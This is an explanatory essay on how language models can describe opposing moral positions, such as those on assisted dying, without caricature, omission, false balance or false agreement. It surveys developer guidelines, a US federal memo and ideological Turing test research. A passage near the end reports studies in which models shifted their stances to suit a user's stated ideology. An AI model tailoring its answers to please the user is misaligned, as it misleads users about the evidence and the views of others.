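# How a language model can state opposing normative positions faithfully without false balance

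## The task of reporting a moral disagreement

Reporting a moral disagreement means describing what each side believes and why, without ruling on who is right. Encyclopaedia editors, journalists, teachers and civil servants have long had to do this. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do it whenever someone asks for the arguments about assisted dying, abortion or immigration. An answer may describe a view in a way that the people who hold it would not accept. An attempt to be fair to everyone may also mislead the reader about what the evidence shows or how far the parties agree.

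"What do the sides say about assisted dying?" is a request for a report. "What do you think about assisted dying?" is a request for a verdict, and "Write the case for assisted dying" is a request for advocacy, which need not give the other side equal space. The standard of faithful reporting applies only to the first request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has separate rules for each. Under these rules, a model pressed to pick a side should remind the user that its answer need not reflect its developer's view (in the worked example, it flips an imaginary coin). A model asked to argue that cities should cap buildings at three storeys should simply write the argument.

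### Where a model's answer comes from

A model's answer to a contested question depends heavily on its developer's choices. The model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, including sermons, court judgments and forum quarrels, and can then continue an argument in almost any voice. The developer next trains it to behave as an assistant. The model produces answers, people or other models score them, and further training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives examples of written character traits that the company has rewarded in this way since early 2024. One is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to discuss abortion or gun control without offering a personal opinion. Anthropic also trains Claude on a much longer statement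 of values, which it calls a constitution, and has Claude use it to write synthetic training data.

The last influence is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic reports that its own system prompt can change Claude's political answers substantially, though not reliably. Businesses that build products on a model write their own instructions and may give it other values. Two products that run on the same model can therefore describe the same dispute differently, and any finding about how "Claude" or "GPT" handles abortion strictly applies only to the model under the instructions tested.

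### Questions of fact and questions of value

An empirical claim is about what is the case, and observation can in principle count for or against it. A normative position is a view about what is good, right or ought to be done, and its holders are the people who sincerely believe it. Most public disputes mix the two. They are thoroughly mixed in the dispute over assisted dying, where a doctor supplies or administers lethal drugs to a patient who asks for them.

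The worry that a narrow assisted-dying law will not stay narrow can be partly checked against the record. Canada's 2016 federal law required that a person's natural death be reasonably foreseeable. A Quebec court struck that condition down in 2019, and Parliament removed it in 2021. Health Canada, the federal health department, counted 16,499 assisted deaths in 2024, about one death in twenty, against roughly a thousand in 2016, when the law was in force for only half the year. Oregon's law took effect in 1997 and still requires a terminal illness with six months or less to live, although legislators have shortened the waiting period for some patients and dropped the residency rule. The state's health authority counted 376 deaths under the law in 2024, fewer than one in a hundred of all deaths. Medical eligibility therefore widened in Canada but not in Oregon. It is harder to establish whether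 legalisation itself tends to cause widening, because few places have long experience of such laws and Canada's change began with a constitutional ruling that another legal system might never produce.

These facts about assisted dying do not settle what the law should be. Supporters commonly appeal to autonomy, arguing that a competent adult should have a say over when and how they die. Many opponents appeal to the sanctity of life, holding that it is wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally, even at that person's request. Others, including many disability-rights campaigners, argue from duties to the vulnerable, and fear that some patients will ask to die because they feel they are a burden. That argument raises both an empirical question, how often this happens, and a normative one, how much risk of a wrongful death a law may accept for the sake of other people's freedom. Two people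 can accept the same Canadian figures and still disagree about whether patients are getting relief they needed or society is growing used to a practice it should never have allowed.

Philosophers call a dispute deep when the parties lack shared premises or standards that could settle it. The term comes from Robert Fogelin's 1985 paper *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, which observes that ordinary argument works because the parties already share many beliefs and ways of resolving their differences. They lack this shared basis when their underlying principles clash. In one of Fogelin's examples, two people may agree on the biology of abortion and reason carefully and without prejudice, yet still disagree about the moral status of the fetus. Fogelin concluded that some disagreements have no rational resolution. Richard Feldman replied in 2005 that one is always available, because both parties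 can suspend judgement when they have no further reasons to offer.

Someone reporting a deep moral disagreement cannot expect to resolve it by adding facts, and any standard of proof borrowed from one of the parties would not be neutral. But not all of the assisted-dying debate is deep. Many people support or oppose a particular bill because of what they believe about its safeguards, and better evidence about those safeguards could change their minds. A report that attributes every difference to values hides this from the reader.

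### Four failures

Each of the following invented sentences could slip by in a fluent answer about assisted dying.

The sentence "Opponents believe that the dying should accept their pain because God has sent it" caricatures opponents of an assisted dying law. A hospice doctor who opposes the law, and who has spent a career relieving pain, would not recognise the belief as their own. Someone may hold it, and caricature is hard to catch partly because a writer can usually find a real person who fits the description.

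The summary "The debate is between people who value choice and people whose religion forbids suicide" leaves out disability-rights campaigners who argue without any religious premise, and religious believers who support a change in the law. A reader new to the subject can't tell from the sentence that anyone is missing.

False balance means presenting views as equally supported when the evidence or expert agreement strongly favours one of them. An example is the sentence "Some observers say that Canada has widened its eligibility rules since 2016, while others say that it has not." The 2021 amendment widened the rules, and the second group has no evidence to the contrary. This case is easy because it concerns a fact. People disagree about whether a purely moral question can suffer from false balance at all.

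A report on assisted dying might say, "Both sides agree that everyone deserves to die with dignity." Most people on both sides would probably accept this sentence. Many supporters of assisted dying would mean that a person should control how and when their life ends. Many opponents would mean that illness cannot reduce a human being's worth and that deliberate killing violates it. The sentence is an example of false agreement, which is wording that makes parties seem to agree when they read it differently or when the writer has left out a real difference.

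Fixing one failure can cause another. Adding positions to repair an omission leaves less room for each, and short summaries tend to become caricatures. Writers who look hard for common ground, to soften a hostile picture of the two camps, can end up with vague statements such as "both sides value dignity."

### What developers and governments now ask for

Two developers have published rules for this kind of answer, and the United States government has set its own conditions since 2025. The developers' rules describe intended behaviour, and both companies acknowledge that their models do not always follow them.

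Anthropic listed six ideal behaviours in November 2025. Claude should:

- avoid unsolicited political opinions and lean towards balanced information;
- stay accurate and comprehensive on any topic;
- make the best case for most viewpoints on request, well enough to pass the ideological Turing test, which asks whether a view's holders would accept the statement as one of their own;
- try to represent multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking;
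- prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones where possible;
- engage respectfully with a range of perspectives.

The demand for accuracy implies some limit on balance, but the list doesn't state it. Anthropic states one in the constitution it published in January 2026. The passage on even-handedness compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serve people across deep moral divides and keep their own opinions to themselves. Anthropic adds that this does not license false balance. Claude should be reticent mainly on questions where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally state it plainly, even if it is unwelcome.

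OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec treats factual and moral questions differently. On a factual question, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question (OpenAI's example is "Should euthanasia be legal?"), it should generally give relevant context, such as laws, social norms and varying cultural perspectives, and take no stance. But if asked whether genocide is justified or whether slavery should be legal, it should clearly state that these are wrong, and it should avoid "false neutrality" where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. The worked example is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, which gives little guidance on borderline cases. When a topic does have several perspectives, the model should present the strongest arguments for each position and allocate attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance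 and evidential support".

That last instruction combines evidential support with acceptance, but a view can be popular and poorly supported by evidence, or the reverse. It is unclear what would count as evidential support on the central moral question about assisted dying, and acceptance of a view varies by country and between the public, doctors and moral philosophers.

A year later, OpenAI rewrote the Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 29 October 2026). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the others are harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care; OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance. The rule on objectivity appears to have survived. According to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *OpenAI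 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, objectivity remains a strong default; users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not drop its neutrality by guessing what the user would like to hear. This fits Mowshowitz's comparison of the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), which found them similar in philosophy and in practice, with the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users fundamentally unchanged.

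The American government has an interest as a customer. When Anthropic published its list, Fortune (2025) reported it in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", which had produced Executive Order 14319 that July. The order sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, tells agencies how to apply them. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan tools, and forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments unless the end user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

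The memo requires vendors to supply a usage policy, documentation on the model, resources for users and a channel for complaints. Agencies may also ask for system prompts or the results of bias tests, and Vought mentions pairs of prompts on political topics as one such test. An agency can terminate the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, stresses that the guidance does not ban any particular model and mainly requires vendors to disclose how theirs works. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) applied the two principles in an acquisition letter. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

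A model could satisfy one of these texts and fall short of another. Anthropic wants a view's holders to recognise their case, while OpenAI wants the strongest arguments, and the strongest argument for a ban on assisted dying might be one that a philosopher made and most supporters of the ban have never heard. Anthropic's stated aim is to treat opposing political viewpoints with equal depth, while OpenAI's is to give them attention in proportion. A minority holds that assisted dying should be open to healthy old people who are tired of life. A model following OpenAI's aim might give that view one sentence, while a model following Anthropic's would give it as much room as its rivals. The federal principle requires neither proportion nor equal depth. It restricts what developers put into a model, so an answer that left out half the positions by accident would not obviously breach it.

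The texts also differ on when a model may stop being neutral and who may turn neutrality off. OpenAI names moral questions that the model should treat as closed. The budget office neither lists any nor defines an "ideological" judgment, so a vendor has to guess whether a flat condemnation of some practice counts as one. The federal text is stricter on customisation. OpenAI lets a developer instruct the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action and acknowledges that the end user may not know about the instruction, although it limits such customisation inside ChatGPT. The federal principle requires that such a judgment be either prompted by the user or readily accessible to them.

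Together, Anthropic's list, the October 2025 Spec and the federal memo address caricature, omission and false balance, but none of them mentions false agreement. A model could tell every user that both sides believe in dying with dignity without plainly breaking any of their rules.

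## Recognition by the people who hold the view

A hospice doctor who opposes assisted dying is well placed to tell whether a summary of the case against it is a caricature. The ideological Turing test, which Anthropic wants Claude to pass, relies on the judgement of people who hold the view being summarised. Psychologists have tried the test on human writers since at least 1972. Some concluded that political opponents understand each other well and others concluded that they do not, partly because the studies scored acceptance in different ways.

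### From Mill to Caplan

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who do not know the case against their opinion have no ground for preferring that opinion. He said they had to hear the opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them" rather than second-hand, and to imagine capable opponents if no real ones existed. But Mill wanted to improve the thinker's own reasoning, and never suggested that opponents should assess the thinker's summary of their case.

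In *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960), Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist who studied conflict, proposed that a debater should begin by restating the other side's position to the other side's satisfaction, and then say under what conditions that position is valid. He took the restatement from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who had recommended it to people in a quarrel. In 2013 the philosopher Daniel Dennett turned the advice into "Rapoport's rules" and set a higher standard. He wrote that the other side should be pleased enough to say, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way" (quoted in Brand, Brady and Stafford, *The Ideological Turing Test*, 2025).

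Rapoport's less demanding standard is better for a report. A writer who meets Dennett's standard by earning an opponent's thanks may have improved the opponent's view, but a reader who wants to know what opponents of assisted dying think needs the view as they hold it. Both rules also assume a single opponent who can reply, whereas assisted dying has millions of opponents who would not all give the same reply.

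In a post on Econlib (2011), the economist Bryan Caplan gave the test its name and proposed that a group vote on the result, rather than a single opponent judging it. Paul Krugman had said in an interview that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives could not explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, wanted to check this with a variant of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge converses with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Caplan would join five liberals with doctorates in social science in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would then face libertarian readers in the same way. Caplan added that the test should compare only people in the same line of work, since an economist's failure to explain a school of political philosophy would prove little.

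Caplan's post contains two standards that can give different results. Caplan defined passing as the ability "to state opposing views as clearly and persuasively as their proponents", but an impostor succeeds in the chat room by going unnoticed among those proponents. An unusually lucid impostor could meet the definition but stand out and lose the vote. Caplan meant both standards for judging a person, as a sign of what he called objectivity and wisdom. Someone checking a model's answer about assisted dying wants to judge a text, and some objections to the test are much weaker when it is used for that purpose.

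### Do holders agree with it?

Almost forty years before the ideological Turing test was named, Dawes, Singer and Lemons (1972) ran a very similar test on students who were "hawks" or "doves" about the Vietnam War. Students from each camp wrote statements that a typical hawk and a typical dove on campus would endorse. Other hawks and doves then accepted or rejected the statements attributed to their own side, some of which the opposing side had written. Caplan's *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test*, in Bet On It, describes the study from a summary by the psychologist Clark McCauley.

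Hawks rejected 16 of 40 dove-written statements as too extreme, but they also rejected 11 of 40 written by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of 40 hawk-written statements and 8 of 40 written by fellow doves. Misunderstanding between the sides could therefore explain five extra rejections by hawks and one by doves. Because people reject many statements from their own side, the rate at which they accept opponents' statements means little without that baseline, and could make opponents seem to caricature each other more often than they do.

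Brand and colleagues used that comparison in their scoring. They recruited 600 writers, 100 from each side of three British controversies: veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each writer imagined talking to someone on their own side and gave three reasons that person might offer, then did the same for someone on the other side. Another 1,200 people, 200 from each of the six camps, rated the reasons on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Ten raters from each camp judged every reason, without knowing which camp its writer was from.

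The researchers set two pass marks in advance. Under the absolute criterion, an imitation passes if a real holder of the view answers "agree" (6) or "strongly agree" (7). Under the relative criterion, it passes if it scores at least the average rating that holders gave to reasons written by their own side, rounded to the nearest whole point.

| Writers and the side they imitated | Average rating by real holders | Holders' average for their own side's reasons | Relative pass mark | Passed, relative | Passed, absolute |
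|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans as non-vegans | 4.46 | 4.49 | 4 | 71% | 32% |
| Non-vegans as vegans | 5.81 | 6.00 | 6 | 71% | 71% |
| Pro-vaccine as anti-vaccine | 5.00 | 5.57 | 6 | 54% | 49% |
| Anti-vaccine as pro-vaccine | 5.21 | 5.96 | 6 | 54% | 54% |
| Leavers as Remainers | 4.88 | 5.12 | 5 | 64% | 46% |
| Remainers as Leavers | 4.97 | 5.23 | 5 | 66% | 44% |

The averages and pass rates come from Brand and colleagues, and the pass marks follow from their rounding rule. One row, for pro-vaccine writers, does not fit that rule, because both criteria should give a pass mark of 6 but the published pass rates differ by five points.

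In all six rows, the imitations scored on average less than one point below the genuine reasons. Brand and colleagues read the results as evidence of high mutual understanding, but leave open whether such pass rates are a surprising success or a surprising failure. The pass mark is near the average score for genuine reasons, so many of those would fail too. A 54% pass rate for imitations should therefore be compared with the pass rate for genuine reasons, not with 100%.

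The two relative scores of 71% in the veganism rows describe different things because the pass marks differed. Non-vegans rated the vegans' imitations 4.46 on average, almost the same as the 4.49 they gave to reasons by fellow non-vegans. Rounding 4.49 set the relative pass mark at 4, which on this scale is "neither agree nor disagree". Vegans reached that mark 71% of the time but reached the absolute mark only 32% of the time. If the baseline had been two hundredths of a point higher, the relative pass mark would have been 5 and the vegans' relative pass rate would have fallen somewhere between 32% and 71%. When non-vegans imitated vegans, the relative and absolute marks were the same, because vegans rated their own side's reasons 6.00 on average. Vegans therefore mostly endorsed what non-vegans wrote in their name, while non-vegans mostly did not object to what vegans wrote in theirs.

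The link between passing the test and tolerance also depends on the criterion. Under the absolute criterion, an estimated 70% of writers on veganism who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. Under the relative criterion, the figures were 58% and 56%.

### Can holders spot the impostor?

In *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* (Experimental History), Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols stayed closer to Turing's test by measuring whether readers could detect impostors. In 2019, before chatbots could have written the statements, 902 American Democrats and Republicans wrote at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because". The openings were assigned at random, so about half the writers were posing as members of the other party. Writers earned a bonus if they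 convinced most of their readers. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements and guessed which were real, for up to $4 in prizes, but did no better than chance.

Readers mostly erred by accepting imitations as genuine. Their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Strong partisans were as good as moderates at writing imitations and at detecting them. Readers rated people posing as Republicans as just as Republican as the real ones.

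Neither Democrats nor Republicans were better at spotting fake members of their own party than fake members of the other. This is the most awkward result for the idea of consulting the people who hold a view, because the reason for consulting them is that they know something about it that outsiders do not. At this length, on a subject as familiar as party loyalty, either they knew nothing extra or the statements gave them no chance to use it.

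The real and fake texts did differ. Nichols trained several statistical classifiers on them. Most failed, but one based on lasso regression, a method that keeps only the features most useful for prediction, was right about 70% of the time, and adding a language model called BERT improved on that. A classifier could succeed even if the fakes described everyone's politics accurately, because it could use other cues. For example, one visitor who tried an online version of the test commented that a statement had seemed real because it was long, rambling and contained a very specific local anecdote.

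Asking judges to pick out a model's text from real testimonies makes sense when the model speaks as someone who holds the view, but it works less well for a report. A good encyclopaedia paragraph on the case against assisted dying does not, and should not, sound like a campaigner explaining how a parent's death changed their mind. Judges would spot it at once, however faithful it was. To test a description written from outside the view, researchers would have to ask people who hold the view to write in the same detached register, and then compare the two.

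### Is it what holders usually say?

Mike Yeomans set a third standard in *The straw man effect* (2022). He asked partisans on both sides of the American health care debate to describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, the 2010 law that extended health insurance, and gave them an incentive to imitate well. He then used language-processing algorithms to compare their descriptions with what real supporters and opponents said.

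Partisans did worse here, showing only a limited ability to reproduce the other side's perspective. Their imitations were generally less extreme than the genuine arguments. People who knew more about politics were better at describing their own side, but not the other side. Yeomans concluded that false beliefs about opponents may be widespread, which is nearly the opposite of what Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols concluded.

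### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict between the two studies comes from which result each emphasized. Yeomans's partisans, like the readers in the party experiment, were poor at telling genuine arguments from imitations, and in both studies statistical analysis found differences between real and imitated text. Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols concluded that the writers passed because human readers failed to spot the imitations, while Yeomans concluded that the writers failed because the texts measurably differed. Neither conclusion is a mistake, since the first concerns whether people can tell the texts apart and the second concerns whether the texts differ.

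In Experimental History, Mastroianni suggests that the difference may be due to the topics, or to the other researchers collecting lists of arguments instead of whole statements. The format cannot explain why Yeomans and the British team disagree, since both collected lists. The topic may well matter, because most American adults have heard many times why people vote Republican, while a supporter of ObamaCare could easily have missed the arguments against it about insurance mandates and premiums. Brand and colleagues also found sizeable differences between topics using a single method.

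The scoring probably matters as well. Suppose a supporter of assisted dying, asked for the other side's reasons, writes that doctors sometimes get a prognosis wrong. Most opponents would agree, so the answer passes a test of agreement, and it might also pass as genuine. But if opponents seldom lead with this reason and talk far more about killing, pressure on the vulnerable and trust in doctors, a summary built on it misrepresents why they oppose the law. Evaluators could detect this only by comparing the summary with what opponents themselves say.

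Milder statements also get higher agreement scores, because a moderate sentence is easier to agree with than a strong one. The hawks and doves of 1972 rejected statements mostly for being too extreme. If imitations tend to be milder than the real thing, as Yeomans found, raters may accept them for that reason. A mild summary might say that opponents "have concerns about" assisted dying when many of them think it is a form of homicide. Those opponents could truthfully agree with the summary, since they do have concerns.

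### What acceptance leaves open

A short statement can pass this test easily because it contains too little to get wrong. A reader of Mastroianni's post objected that nobody could tell from the sentence "I am a Republican" whether its author was one, and asked how a paragraph was so different. Nearly every opponent of assisted dying would accept the statement "Human life is precious and the law should protect it", but so would many supporters, and it doesn't explain why anyone opposes assisted dying.

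Agreeing with a reason is also different from recognising it as one's own. A doctor who campaigns for legal assisted dying may fully accept that some patients will feel pressure to ask for it, and still see this as the other side's argument. The British raters were asked how strongly they agreed with each statement as a reason for or against the position, but not whether it was their own reason. Non-vegans gave pro-vegan reasons an average of 4.55, slightly more than the 4.49 they gave to their own side's reasons. Judged by those scores, an average argument for veganism would pass as an account of why people are not vegans. Many non-vegans have probably never adopted a position on veganism, so they are poorly placed to judge whether one has been stated faithfully.

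Brand and colleagues also edited the texts before anyone rated them, to put every statement in the first person and to remove mockery that would have given the impostors away. One writer had described vaccine refusers as "idiots" who expect to become magnetic or have trackers in them, but raters saw only a first-person statement of that expectation. Contempt is part of what makes a description unfair, so the pass rates show how well people can supply the content of opposing reasons after someone else has removed the insults. A language model is unlikely to write "idiots", but it can still distance itself from one side with phrases like "claim to believe" or "so-called". An evaluator who edits those out removes some of the evidence about whether the description is fair.

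The economist Noah Smith objected more generally in Noahpinion (2014) that people can pass the test without understanding anything. Smith borrowed from the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Smith argued that an ideology has a limited stock of questions and answers, so an impostor can memorise them. To show this, Smith copied a defence of the axiom that "humans act" from the website of the Mises Institute, which promotes the Austrian school of economics. Smith said he did not understand a word of it, but expected an examiner from that school to be impressed.

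Commenters on Smith's post replied that the same objection would apply to school exams, and that mathematics teachers deal with rote learners by setting unfamiliar problems. One argued that if someone can reproduce an ideology just by reciting the right sentences, there is nothing more to understand. Brand and colleagues grant the narrower point that a test of mimicry cannot reveal what the mimic believes. They defend the test by arguing that representing other people's beliefs accurately is necessary for productive disagreement, though perhaps not sufficient.

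Much of Smith's objection does not apply when the test is of a text. An accurate paragraph about Austrian economics is useful to readers even if its author copied it without understanding it. Understanding matters when readers ask about something the paragraph does not cover. Suppose a model states that intentionally killing an innocent person is always wrong, and Catholic opponents of assisted dying accept this as a statement of their view. A user then asks whether these opponents would also forbid switching off a ventilator, or giving a dying patient enough morphine to risk shortening their life. Catholic teaching allows a patient to refuse burdensome treatment that offers little benefit. It also allows pain relief that may hasten death, provided that death is not the aim. A model with only the general principle to work from might well answer that they would forbid both.

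Smith also complained that, in practice, a challenge to pass the test is usually a demand that the opponent adopt the challenger's terms and some of the challenger's premises. This is a real drawback of letting people judge descriptions of their own views. Some supporters of assisted dying will not accept any description that contains the word "suicide", and some opponents will not accept one that avoids it. Anthropic asks Claude to prefer neutral terms where it can, so Claude may need to avoid using a phrase in its own voice even when one side insists on it. It can avoid much of this problem by attributing the phrase to the people who use it. For example, "Supporters call this medical aid in dying, because they think that 'suicide' misdescribes someone who is already dying" reports the term and the reason for it without adopting either.

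People who hold a view can also reject a faithful statement of it because it is unflattering. A fair account of the case for banning assisted dying might say that supporters of the ban accept that some people will die in distress that medicine could not relieve. Many thoughtful supporters say this themselves, but others would prefer a summary that left it out. A group may also welcome a description that is kinder than its actual views. An evaluator therefore can't tell whether a statement is fair and complete just from how many holders accept it, and needs to know what the others object to.

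### Longer texts and live questioning

Mastroianni proposes two harder versions of the test. Impostors might run out of material if they had to write 1,000 words instead of 100, and they might give themselves away if judges could question them. But sincere people may also sound unconvincing over 1,000 words, and everyone may look suspicious under questioning. This is a reason to test people who hold the view in the same way, as Caplan's chat room would have done.

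Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, came closer to a live test. They paired American students who held the same view on an issue such as abortion and assigned half of the participants to argue for the side they opposed. The pairs had 25 minutes to prepare and 25 minutes to debate in an anonymous chat, and other students then read the log and judged who was pretending. But the study was designed to find out whether arguing the other side reduces hostility (it did, and the effect of debating was still detectable about two weeks later). The pretender's debating partner shared the pretender's real opinion, so nobody who sincerely held the impersonated view questioned the pretender. The judges' bonus depended on agreeing with the majority of judges, which rewards a shared stereotype as much as a correct guess.

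Letting judges question respondents doesn't guarantee that they will spot an impostor either. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a live Turing test in Finnish in which judges tried to work out which of their respondents was a language model. In 36 games, they decided correctly in 17, wrongly in 16, and could not decide in three. The paper points out that such figures alone cannot separate skilful imitation from weak judging. The same caution applies to tests with political impostors, which is a reason to give the judges good questions in advance. For assisted dying, the questions could cover cases like the ventilator and the morphine, because people who hold the view have usually thought about them and people who have memorised it may not have.

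### A criterion for a model's answer

These experiments support a comparative test. Evaluators recruit people who sincerely hold a position and show them the model's unedited statement of it, mixed in with similar statements by other people who hold the position. The statements should have the same length and register, and nothing should mark one as the model's. The evaluators ask, "Is this a fair statement of your own view?", which measures recognition more closely than "Do you agree?" They also ask what is wrong or missing.

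The model's statement passes if holders accept it about as often as they accept statements by their own side. Let *M* be the share of holders who accept the model's statement, *H* the average share who accept a statement by a fellow holder, and *d* a margin chosen in advance. The statement passes if *M* ≥ *H* − *d*. Evaluators should publish *M* and *H* as well as the verdict, because the veganism figures show that a statement can pass even when holders are generally indifferent.

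The test should also include control statements that are deliberate caricatures or arguments for the opposite position. Holders should accept these far less often than *H*. If they don't, the panel can't tell a faithful statement from an unfaithful one, and the model's pass isn't evidence of faithfulness. Judging by their ratings, the British non-vegans would probably have failed this check.

The panels have to be fairly large. If about 70% of the people who hold a view accept each of two statements, and a separate group of 100 judges each one, the difference between the two rates is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. Reducing that to five points takes roughly 650 people per statement, or fewer if the same people judge both.

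A slogan could pass every test described so far, so evaluators need two measures besides holders' acceptance. First, they can ask holders for their reasons before showing them anything, then count how many of the common reasons appear in the model's statement. Second, they can ask the model about follow-up cases and have the holders grade its answers. Evaluators should also report the results separately for each group on the panel. If most of the opponents on a panel are devout, the statement "Opponents believe that only God may take a life" could score very well on average even if every disability-rights campaigner on the panel says it isn't their view.

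## How language models portray views, tested against their holders

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have asked people who hold a view to judge a current model's statement of it alongside statements by their own side. Harvey (2025), in *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, reports that Anthropic trains Claude to pass the ideological Turing test. But in Anthropic's published test of political bias, another language model grades the answers.

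A few recent studies come close to testing a model's portrayal of a view against the people who hold it. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), from Google DeepMind, people tried to tell whether a human or a model had written justifications for moral and non-moral choices. They did better than chance but stayed below 75% accuracy. The researchers did not ask them to judge a statement of their own position. PsyPost's *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech* describes an experiment in which members of the public rated a model's impersonations of public figures as more authentic, coherent and relevant than the figures' real answers. If a panel of people who hold a view compared a model's statement of it with their own, they might prefer the model's for its polish alone.

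*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) put 150 everyday ethical questions to 27 models and found that they brought up religion less than people expect. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), those expectations came from a survey in which 1,125 American adults gave 11,250 ratings of whether they expected religion to appear in an answer. The scoring checks only whether an answer mentions religion, so naming a faith, one of its customs or one of its leaders earns full marks. An answer that caricatured Catholic teaching on assisted dying would therefore score as well as one that Catholics would accept.

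Evaluators should also collect a model's statement from a user whose views it cannot infer, and only then show the statement to the panel, a precaution rarely needed with human writers. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that ten models shifted their own stance on political topics to suit the wording of the question and the user's stated ideology. Questions built on opposing premises produced stances that differed by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale. The study measured the models' own stances rather than their descriptions of other people's views, but those descriptions may well shift in the same way. If a prompt revealed that the user opposed assisted dying, the model might describe the case against it more favourably than it would for a supporter.

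The rest of the evidence is indirect. Researchers have compared what models write with group members' own writing or survey answers, mostly using models that have since been replaced.

### Playing a holder and describing a view

A model told to answer as an opponent of assisted dying is impersonating someone who holds the view, while a report needs the model to describe what opponents think. These tasks have different standards. Partisans hold mistaken beliefs about each other, so a faithful impersonation of a Republican would include some misconceptions about Democrats, which would be errors in a description of Democrats. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) tests whether simulated partisans reproduce such misperceptions.

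Impersonation also depends on qualities that are useless in a report. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes a classic Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human only 36% of the time when it was not told to adopt a character. Models that were told to adopt one could pass, which one of the researchers attributed to humanlike mistakes rather than displays of knowledge.

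Most of the research concerns role-playing, because social scientists hoped that models could stand in for survey respondents. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) traces the debate over whether they can to two papers from 2023. Argyle and colleagues gave a model short demographic backstories and found that the distribution of its answers correlated with that of the matching groups. Santurkar and colleagues found large mismatches between models' opinions and those of American demographic groups, even when they steered the model towards the group. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) tabulates later work, which includes positive, mixed and negative findings.

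Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared the two tasks in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, using 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 American adults. They divided the respondents into twenty groups by race, gender and ideology. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now superseded OpenAI model, first answered each question twenty times as a member of each group. In a separate request, it estimated what share of the group would choose each answer. The estimates matched the real distribution better in 77.3% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. The impersonated answers were much too alike, with a standard deviation that averaged 0.423 below the human figure, compared with 0.042 above it for the estimates. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) cites an earlier study by Meister and colleagues that also found models better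 at describing a group's opinions than at role-playing its members.

This is encouraging for reports, though less so than it looks. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) ran a similar comparison on the World Values Survey with three open-weight models, which anyone can download. On 37% of the questions, the answer a model rated most common in a group differed from the answer it was most likely to give when answering as a member. Neither method was clearly better at identifying the group's actual most common answer. The stated percentages scored higher because they were more spread out, as human opinion usually is.

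A spread-out guess can also score well by luck. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their people's opinions matched the percentages one model stated when the prompt named no country. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly across the options, so a model that spread its percentages evenly would match them closely even if it knew nothing about Mongolia.

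Survey percentages also leave out people's reasons, which are most of what a reader wants from an account of a moral disagreement. *Justice After Identity* (2026) proposes giving the same dilemmas to people and to models assigned matching identities, then comparing their reasons, confidence and variety within each group as well as their average choices. It recommends including people whose identities suggest conflicting views. A devout Christian who supports assisted dying would be a good case, because a model that relied on the word "Christian" would probably get that person's view wrong.

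### Views as outsiders describe them

The most direct evidence that models speak for groups as outsiders would comes from *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The researchers recruited 3,200 people and studied 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves. Others answered as members of a group they did not belong to. For example, a White participant might answer as a Black person. The researchers told four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open-weight models) to speak from the perspective of the same identities.

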